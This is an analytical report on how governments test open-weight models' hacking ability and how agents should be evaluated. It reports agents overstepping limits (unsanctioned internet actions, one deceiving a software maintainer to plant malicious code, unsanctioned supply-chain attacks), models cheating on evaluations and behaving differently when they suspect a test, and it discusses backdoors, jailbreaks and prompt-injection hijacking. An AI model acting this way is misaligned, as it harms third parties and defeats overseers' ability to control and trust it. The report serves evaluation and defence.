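The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July. NIST published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flaw and tries to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing V8 to running arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome.

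The other test, "The Last Ones", is a cyber range, a practice network that experts build for attackers to break into. It imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

The comparison models were GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June, and the leading American closed models, which the institutes did not name. The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

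| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Flaws that led to full code execution | 0 of 41 | Not reported | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | Not reported | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the most reliable |

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but never ran its own code on the target. All of its credit came from the earlier stages, so officials who saw only the average would miss the most important difference between the models, which is whether each one managed to run its own code.

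NIST drew 95% confidence intervals on its charts but did not give their values in the text, though they can be roughly estimated from the counts. Kimi K3 had no successes in 41 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 9%, so it was clearly behind models that succeeded half the time. The network test is less certain because one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, and seven in ten with a rate from 35% to 93%. The institutes also placed Kimi K3 on a combined scale of hacking ability, where its interval is wider than the other models' because the estimate comes from ExploitBench alone.

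The institutes called the results preliminary. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route its designers put there on purpose. All the ExploitBench flaws are in one piece of software, so a model might do better or worse on other software. The institutes still concluded from the one complete attack that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it a way in.

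The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards. Kimi K3 kept its safeguards but still attempted the attacks. This is a reasonable way to compare ability, but it overstates the difference for an ordinary criminal, who would have to get past the closed models' safeguards, while Kimi K3's would do little to stop them.

The institutes reported no results for a retrained Kimi K3, so their figures are closer to a minimum estimate of what an altered version could do.

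### Earlier and later evaluations

The American centre, CAISI, covered more subjects in its 2025 evaluations, but the models it tested are now out of date. That September, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the hacking and software engineering tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and reported a score of 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 49.5% for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

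CAISI later evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and then GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. As of late November, the newest model evaluation on NIST's list of CAISI's work is of Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

The security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was Irregular's best result so far for an openly available model. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. According to the headline of 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), it found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code.

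Britain published the most recent government result on 8 December. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's newest open-weight model with an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest range. On another, called Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With so few attempts, a difference of one success does not show that either model is better.

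The machines in Doing Life run antivirus software and follow basic security guidance, which answers one criticism of the July test. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. Evaluators had disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5, but they used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot supplied it, and it refused nothing.

Moonshot had tried to prevent this by reducing the model's offensive abilities before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Maier says the reduction targeted the ability to write working exploits, which is only one of the skills an attacker needs in a network. It may have worked on that skill without much affecting the others, or it may have been weak. Evaluators could learn more by running the model on ExploitBench, where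 its predecessor's score is already public.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Governments often summarise such results as a lag in months. To compute this lag, evaluators score an open model, find the first closed model that did at least as well, and count the time between their release dates.

In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate comes from 70 short tasks, which each model attempted five times. The tasks range from problems for technically trained beginners to ones that need over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

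The higher figure comes from The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. UK AISI regards this result as weaker evidence because it tested on only a few ranges. When a model stalls partway through a network, evaluators also can't easily tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in October that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind the leading closed models at hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases this estimate on an index that combines several hacking tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had reached 171.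 Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

CAISI also combines its benchmarks before it estimates a lag. It uses a form of item response theory, the method that Ellison and colleagues applied to biology tests. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty d, the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. In May, on a rescaled version of θ, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, each with a margin of 28 points. Every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success, so if GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should solve it about 7% of the time. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, but hacking was only one of five equally weighted subjects, so that figure doesn't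 measure the lag in hacking alone.

In December, AI researcher and author Sebastian Raschka made a similar comparison of general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open model, he looked for the first public closed model with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model that Anthropic had released 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights.

| Open model | What the tests covered | Estimated lag | Source |
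|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months | DeepSeek's results, as CAISI read them |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects, including hacking | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | A simulated company network | Just under 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Several hacking tests | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |
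| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 2 months at release, 3 by December | Raschka |

The choice of dates explains some of the variation. Epoch AI measured the lag back from October, two months after Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. Measured from the launch date, the same scores give a lag of roughly four to five months, so the British and Epoch AI figures don't show that the gap widened between July and October. Raschka's estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro likewise grew from 64 to 93 days over a month, although neither of the models being compared had changed.

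The choice of tests can matter even more. V4 Pro looked two months behind on DeepSeek's own results and eight months behind on CAISI's. Developers can pick benchmarks that suit them, and a model's training data may include public test questions. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results and included some that are not public. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

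Other biases make open models look weaker than they are. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated them because it made no special effort to get the best performance from each one. Equal token limits also don't account for price. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's, though this helps only if the cheaper model sometimes succeeds.

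However, laboratories may have stronger closed models that they haven't released, in which case open models are further behind the true frontier than these figures suggest.

A small error in a score can also cause a large error in the estimate of how many months one model trails another. In Epoch AI's data on general ability, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of GPT-5, which was eight months older, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which was less than two months older. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because the intervals of all the models are skewed in the same direction, which suggests that they share some of their error.

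The danger can also grow while the lag stays the same. UK AISI concluded in December that the lag had "broadly held", but that the hacking ability of models anyone could download had increased. Officials can therefore use a lag of five months to plan defences, but not to judge whether a particular model is too dangerous to publish.

### Ability before and after retraining

A full test should begin by measuring the model's raw ability on unpublished tasks, with good tools and without safeguards. Most recent government tests of Chinese models have focused on hacking, and UK AISI warns that its results are not evidence of other abilities, so evaluators would need to add tests in biology and chemistry.

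Some tests should use real software. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This is better evidence of danger than a benchmark score, although an attacker would still have to get victims to visit a web page, which is all they would need to do for the attack to work.

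Next, evaluators should retrain the model and test it again, because two models with the same score at release might differ in what they know. A developer may have left dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model lacks the knowledge, or may have taught the model not to use what it knows, which further training can often undo.

Evaluators can retrain a model with several budgets to tell whether its developer removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 hacking tasks as published, 35 after $5,000 of extra training, and 38 after $100,000, and officials want to review any model that can solve 30. The published model would look safe, but a small criminal group could raise its score above the review threshold. Most of the gain would also come from the first $5,000, which suggests that the developer had hidden the ability rather than removed it.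 If $100,000 raised the score only to 23, the developer's precautions would be much more convincing.

This would be a good way to test Moonshot's reductions in Kimi K3.1 Pro. The weights have been public since 4 November, so evaluators no longer need the company's permission.

Evaluators should publish only the budget, the scores and a general description of such retraining, so that their report doesn't become a guide for attackers.

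### How long the safeguards last

Once the weights are public, the main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse, which UK AISI describes as often easy to reverse. A useful test therefore measures how many hours of work and how much spending on computing it takes to remove a safeguard, and how much of the model's ability remains afterward.

Some open-weight models have almost no safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve either research or harm, and the model refused none of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's hacking tasks, but UK AISI got around the refusals with little trouble.

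For an organisation that uses a model honestly, the built-in safeguards matter more. A hospital that installs an open model isn't trying to remove its safeguards, but outsiders may try to trick the model. When CAISI tested a common trick for getting models to answer overtly malicious requests in September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests, against 8% for the American comparison models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. Evaluators should report these results separately from how hard the safeguards are to remove, because they inform a different decision.

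### Hidden behaviour and political bias

A model can also contain a backdoor, a behaviour that its makers or an intruder trained into it and that appears only after a certain cue. A coding model might usually write safe programs but write faulty ones when a request mentions a particular agency. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor. If one phrase in a million triggers it, 10,000 random requests have only about a 1% chance of including that phrase.

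Evaluators are more likely to find behaviour triggered by particular cues if they choose likely ones, such as the names of ministries, weapons programmes or political movements, and compare the model's work with and without them. With open weights, they can also study the model's internal activity. Finding nothing does not prove that the model has no such behaviour, and an official letter should state this.

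Political bias is easier to measure because it appears in ordinary answers. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking the same kinds of questions in four languages and counted how often its answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The rate was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the bias.

The test counted only that party's talking points, so it couldn't detect a slant in any other direction. The Commerce Department also presented the September 2025 evaluation as one of "American vs. adversary AI", which may make foreign readers doubt its neutrality. Asking a broader set of questions and running the same tests on American open models would be more persuasive. Bias should affect whether a government buys a model or warns people about it, but it shouldn't count towards a threshold for dangerous ability,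 because it doesn't make the model better at hacking.

### Derived models and later retests

No government can test every derivative of a popular open model. Evaluators could test the most downloaded ones, any that their makers advertise for hacking or biology, and a random sample of the rest. Officials could worry less about the other derivatives if ten chosen for their hacking skills scored no better than the original. If a university's adaptation scored much higher, officials would know the original test had missed something.

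Evaluators should pay particular attention to smaller versions. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even compressed to half a byte per parameter it would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer has. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip catch up with the frontier within about a year. Evaluators should therefore record what hardware a dangerous version needs and check again when someone produces a smaller one.

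Retesting is simpler for open models, because evaluators can keep an exact copy of the weights and run it again whenever better tools appear. UK AISI scored old and new models on the same 70 tasks to compare them over time. It also needs harder tests, because several models can now complete The Last Ones. A sensible plan would repeat both the fixed tasks and the harder tests every six months, and whenever a new tool clearly improves what models can do.

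*China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* quotes Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face as saying that safety increasingly depends on "the whole system around a model". Evaluators therefore also need the methods they use to test agents.

### After a bad result on a foreign model

If tests show that a model already released in China is dangerous, no government can recall it. Officials could ask download sites and cloud companies to stop offering it, which would inconvenience casual users, but existing copies would remain. Officials can also use purchasing rules to keep it out of government systems, though this protects only those systems.

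Helping defenders is more promising. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to put basic protections in place and to use AI to defend themselves. A detailed test can lead to more specific advice. The Firefox result, for example, shows that software makers should shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, because attackers can now exploit the flaw cheaply during that time. Defenders with early access to the best closed models could also look first for the kinds of flaw the open model finds most easily.

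A bad result may also influence a developer's next release. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 and gave safety as a reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed it was the first Chinese laboratory to do so publicly, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Moonshot's reductions in October were also voluntary. Neither developer was accountable to Washington, but both had reason to avoid a reputation for arming criminals. American and British evaluators could offer them private results before publication, as they do for companies at home. This would require some trust between the governments, and Beijing might refuse the offer.

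Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar abilities.

### Evidence for and against the American exemption

The administration exempted open-weight models from its review in August, when they seemed clearly weaker than the best closed ones. The December result weakens the case for that exemption. In June the government considered Claude Mythos 5 sensitive enough for export controls. Five months later, anyone could download a model that did about as well on the new British ranges. If Mythos 5 needed review because of its hacking ability, an American open model with the same ability would need it at least as much.

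However, Kimi K3.1 Pro also strengthens the marginal-risk argument for the exemption, because reviewing a weaker American model would now prevent little harm. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model when its weights came out on 1 December, scored 323 on Raschka's measure of general ability, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If tests showed that Ergo was also behind in hacking, biology and chemistry, even after retraining, there would be a good case for letting Amazon publish without delay.

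The amount of real damage matters too. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and that little had visibly changed. By 30 October, after a wave of serious software flaws that some people called "Black October", he still largely held that view but was "nervous about it" (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). Public reports rarely establish which model an attacker used, so the number of attacks in a given month can't show whether open models are adding to the damage. Incident investigators' records would be more useful. If investigators began to find open models behind many successful attacks that less skilled criminals could not have carried out before, the exemption would be much harder to defend.

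The exemption would also be harder to justify if reviews led developers to make lasting improvements. If evaluators found that a developer could remove a dangerous skill before release and that $100,000 of retraining did not bring it back, the review would give the developer a practical step to take. Reviews would achieve much less if every such removal failed.

The most important missing evidence is about the models the exemption covers. The open-weight evaluations on NIST's list all seem to be of Chinese models, with American ones such as gpt-oss included only for comparison. CAISSI could start with Ergo, since it can download the weights without asking Amazon. If a retrained Ergo gave people more help with a biological weapon than any model they could already download, that result alone would be a strong reason to end the exemption for models of that kind.

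## What tests of tool-using systems need to cover

A model on its own answers a request once and stops. An agent can keep working because its scaffold returns the result of each action to the model, which then chooses the next action, until the agent finishes or uses up its budget. A test of single answers can't show what an agent can do over many steps.

Small improvements at each step compound over a long task. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as in UK AISI's practice network The Last Ones. An agent that completes each step 90% of the time would complete the whole attack about 3% of the time. If a better scaffold raised its success at each step to 98%, it would complete the attack about 52% of the time, but a test of single steps would show a rise of only eight percentage points.

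Asking a model how it would behave is also a poor substitute for watching it work. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, UK AISI, 2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 often carried out simulated attacks that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people.

### How the set-up changes the result

UK AISI's first trends report found that scaffolding was still a key factor in improving models' abilities, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). A scaffold might save notes when a task exceeds the model's working memory, or make the model check its plan before acting. Evaluators who try only one simple scaffold may mostly be measuring that scaffold's weaknesses, so they should also test the scaffold customers will use.

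Tools and permissions affect the risk even when the model stays the same. If an agent that handles invoices misreads a bill, the mistake wastes a minute of an employee's time when the agent can only draft payments, but may cost the company the full amount when it can send money. Evaluators should test an agent with the permissions customers normally grant, and again with the broadest ones a careless customer might grant.

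Test results also depend on time and computing budgets. UK AISI found that raising the computing limit changed which tasks agents could solve and how fast the frontier seemed to advance, so evaluators should report results at several budgets. If an agent solves 15% of tasks with one million tokens, 35% with ten million and 37% with 100 million, a larger budget would probably add little. If it solved 55% with 100 million, its limit would still be unknown. UK AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise, which could save a small team money.

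The number of attempts can change the result as much as the budget can, and an attacker may need only one success. Suppose an agent solves a task in 10% of single attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the agent has about a 65% chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts.

But attempts are often not independent. Suppose the 10% is an average over ten networks, and the agent always breaks into one of them and never into the other nine. Ten attempts on the same network would then be no better than one. Failed attempts can also alert defenders. If they lock the attacker out after three failures, the chance of success falls from 65% to 27%. Agents that can learn from earlier attempts, however, may do better than 65%. In UK AISI's July tests, some agents left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.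 Evaluators should clear away such leftovers between attempts. They should also publish the results for each task, because an average hides differences between tasks.

Agents can also work as a team, dividing up a task or checking each other's work. Evaluators need to test the team as a whole, because they can't work out how well it will do from one member's score. If ten agents use a million tokens each, evaluators should compare them with one agent that has ten million. Otherwise they can't tell whether an improvement came from the teamwork or just from the extra tokens.

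### From short exercises to simulated networks

Government hacking tests usually start with "capture-the-flag" exercises, which are short tasks where the model has to find hidden text. These take few resources to run, and each tests a narrow skill. But they are becoming too easy for models, because the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete in one of UK AISI's test sets has been doubling every few months.

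Cyber ranges require an agent to combine many skills and keep track of a plan. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

In UK AISI's December test, Claude Mythos 5 completed the Doing Life range in two of ten attempts. If its true success rate were 20%, an attacker with ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 89% of the time. But two successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2.5% to 56%, so the attacker's chance could be as low as 22% or close to certain. Ten attempts can show that an attack is possible, but they are too few to estimate precisely how often it would work.

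In July 2025, an international government exercise tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information as well as hacking. The network of government institutes completed its first best-practice document a year later, but UK AISI reported that members were still raising open questions about how to evaluate agents.

Cheating is one difficulty in testing tool-using systems. Every model UK AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. More capable models did not cheat more often, which the institute takes as a sign that training, as well as ability, affects how often a model cheats. Asking the model afterwards is not a reliable check, because models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI therefore uses an automated monitor and has staff read the records before it publishes a result.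 This takes time, and cheating can still spoil an evaluation, as it did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Misuse, hijacking and overreach

Agents need separate tests for three ways they can cause harm: carrying out a user's harmful request, being hijacked by an outsider, and exceeding their permissions without anyone telling them to.

| | Misuse | Hijacking | Overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wants the harmful action | The user | An outsider who plants instructions in content the agent reads | Nobody |
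| Example | A criminal uses an agent to break into a hospital | A web page tells a shopping agent to send card details to a stranger | An agent that was asked to free disk space deletes the backups |
| What to measure | What the agent can achieve, and how well its safeguards hold | How often it follows planted instructions | How often it exceeds its permissions during ordinary work |

A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence of a good result on the others. For example, an agent that isn't good enough at hacking to be useful to a criminal may still follow any instruction hidden in an email.

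In a hijacking test, evaluators might ask an agent to summarise 50 emails, one of which contains a planted instruction. They should also score the summary, because an agent that ignored every email would be safe from hijacking but useless. Evaluators should adapt the planted instructions to the agent, since real attackers will. Even a low failure rate can be serious. If 2% of planted instructions work, an attacker who sends 100 independent ones has an 87% chance that at least one succeeds.

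The newest public government comparison of this kind seems to be CAISI's from September 2025. DeepSeek's model did much worse in it than the American models, though all of them are now old.

Evaluators can test for overreach by giving an agent a job it can't finish within its permissions and leaving a password where the agent will find it. A good agent stops and reports the problem. UK AISI ran simulations in September 2026 to see whether agents would carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which involve tampering with software that other people install. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out these attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

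Tests can easily miss rare failures. An agent that exceeds its permissions in 1% of jobs has a 37% chance of getting through 100 test runs without doing so. If a company gave it 10,000 jobs a day, it would exceed its permissions in about 100 of them.

The US government also separates hijacking from overreach. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. An action that results from planted instructions doesn't count, because an adversary directed it. The distinction is useful for choosing a fix, since screening the content an agent reads may prevent hijacking but won't stop an agent that oversteps on its own.

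### The incidents of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their agents had got into outside organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported three incidents in July. In early August, Meta said one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service while the security firm Irregular was testing the model (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*).

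Irregular meant to keep its test environment off the internet but misconfigured it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had also got online there, although they had been told they had no internet access. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real one, apparently by mistake. Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents with other laboratories' models in the same environment.

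UK AISI's incident was different because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

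Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These figures don't show how often the models would do this in ordinary use, because evaluators had switched off some safeguards and some agents had used what earlier agents left behind. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules.

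The agents' instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. The set-up was partly to blame, as UK AISI acknowledges, but some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Evaluators should test agents with both clear and vague instructions, since real users often write vague ones. Better instructions may be enough for an agent that oversteps only when its instructions are vague, but one that oversteps either way needs technical limits that it can't ignore.

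On 12 October, the AI Security Institute said that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems, and that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. Developers could reduce these early risks by having an agent tested before first giving it broad access to their own systems. The institute hopes the practices it works out with developers will later inform formal technical standards.

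### Containing a test and choosing who runs it

The incidents also delayed testing. UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations and was not ready to resume most of its work until around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Pauses like these leave governments with less information about new models.

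UK AISI's staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, check that tasks are solvable as intended, and monitor agents while they work. The monitoring addresses the most obvious weakness, which was slow detection. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but the security team didn't notice it until 28 July. The team then stopped every run within about an hour.

The American practices are voluntary, but *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) called them the government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. NIST, NSA and CISA advise evaluators to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. Where possible, agents should run on single-use machines and reach only approved addresses through a monitored gateway. Evaluators should also rehearse their response to an incident.

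Australia published similar advice on 12 November in *Securing AI testing environments*, a guide aimed at small and medium-sized businesses as well as large ones. The guide warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards to control the risk. AISI (2026) likewise concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

An agent tested without internet access may score too low because it can't download the tools a real attacker would use. Evaluators could avoid much of this problem by copying common tools into the closed network beforehand.

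A small developer can probably run question-based tests and short hacking exercises safely on machines with no internet connection. Testing a highly capable agent with its safeguards off and a live internet connection is much riskier. Someone has to watch the network and be able to stop the test at any hour, and a 40-person firm may not have the staff for that. Expertise alone is not enough, since both UK AISI and Irregular specialise in this work. Before choosing an evaluator, a developer should ask how it isolates its tests, how quickly it can stop them, and whether anyone has tried to break out of the test environment.

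OpenAI said in August that it would review its arrangements with outside testers, including how it assesses requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. Stricter terms seem sensible after the summer's incidents, but small evaluators might not be able to meet them and would then have access only to the public version of a model. Governments could help by letting approved evaluators use a shared, well-secured test environment.

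### When a model suspects a test

An agent might behave better when it suspects a test. When UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Passing a test is less convincing evidence of safety if the agent can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that an agent is prone to serious overreach, and an agent without this problem always passes their test. If an agent with the problem can't recognise the test and passes 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of a problem from 20% to about 2%. If it usually recognises the test and passes 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 17%.

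A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it would in real use. In a November post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argued that developers should measure how much this suspicion changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic had reported that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but cheema thought the company gave little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

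Evaluators could measure whether an agent behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested by giving it the same jobs in two forms, one with obvious signs of a test and one based closely on real work. If the agent exceeded its permissions in 1% of the obvious tests and 5% of the realistic ones, they would know that the usual test underestimated the problem. But convincing imitations of real work are hard to build. When UK AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a closed test environment, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

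Bad behaviour in a test is still informative when the model suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat the bad behaviour as important evidence anyway. An agent that reasons this way in a test could also mistake real people for simulated ones in real use.

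### One company's model in another company's agent

Many agents combine a large company's model with a smaller company's software. For example, a 12-person firm might build an agent to pay invoices. The model's developer may have tested the model with its own tools but never with access to a bank account. The firm knows exactly what its agent can access but can't retrain the model. Neither company can test everything alone, so it makes sense for each to test what it controls.

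| What to test | Who is best placed to do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities with good tools | The model's developer, with government evaluators | Every agent built on the model may have them |
| Resistance to hijacking | Both companies | The developer can train the model to resist, and the builder knows what content the agent reads |
| Staying within permissions | The agent's builder | It decides which permissions the agent has |
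| Behaviour after a model update | The agent's builder, after notice from the developer | An update can make earlier results obsolete |

Official rules don't yet divide the work this clearly. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and add only that the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy agents. The White House's June order covers the hacking ability of "AI models", so it is unclear whether a firm that builds only the scaffold can ask if its agent is covered. In the EU, the guideline for modified models is based on the amount of training computation, so adding tools to a model would not by itself make a firm take on the model developer's duties.

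This could leave a gap when a builder makes a model much more dangerous. Suppose a firm adds specialised hacking tools to a model that was well below the government's threshold, and the complete agent now exceeds it. The developer's test results would no longer apply to the product customers can use. The government should then test the complete agent, and the developer should share its earlier results so that evaluators don't have to repeat that work. An agent that books restaurants would need only a short test for hijacking and overreach.

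Each company may still try to rely on the other's tests. A contract could prevent some of this by requiring the developer to share its test results for the exact model version and give notice before changing it, and by requiring the builder to keep records of what the agent does. A small builder using an open-weight model may get no help from the developer, but it can keep using the version it tested.

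### How to tell whether a test predicts behaviour in use

Evaluators can use an agent's test results to predict how it will do on similar tasks from the same set. But *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that it is unclear how well an ability shown in one context carries over to another. This is an even bigger problem for predicting an agent's conduct, because users will give it jobs and permissions that nobody thought to test.

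The most direct way to check a test would be to compare predictions based on it with what happens in use. Before release, evaluators could test 20 agents and predict how often each would exceed its permissions per 1,000 jobs. The companies using the agents would then count the actual cases over six months, using the same definition. The test would deserve much more trust if the agents that did worst in it also exceeded their permissions most often in use, and if most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two of the actual rates. If an agent exceeded its permissions 20 times per 1,000 jobs when evaluators had predicted two, the evaluators would need to find out what the test had missed.

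Companies will not notice every case, so reviewers should also read a random sample of unflagged jobs. To test for hijacking, evaluators could send harmless planted instructions to agents already in use, with the operators' consent, and see whether the agents follow them as often as they did in the laboratory. As of early December 2026, no government body seems to have published such a comparison.
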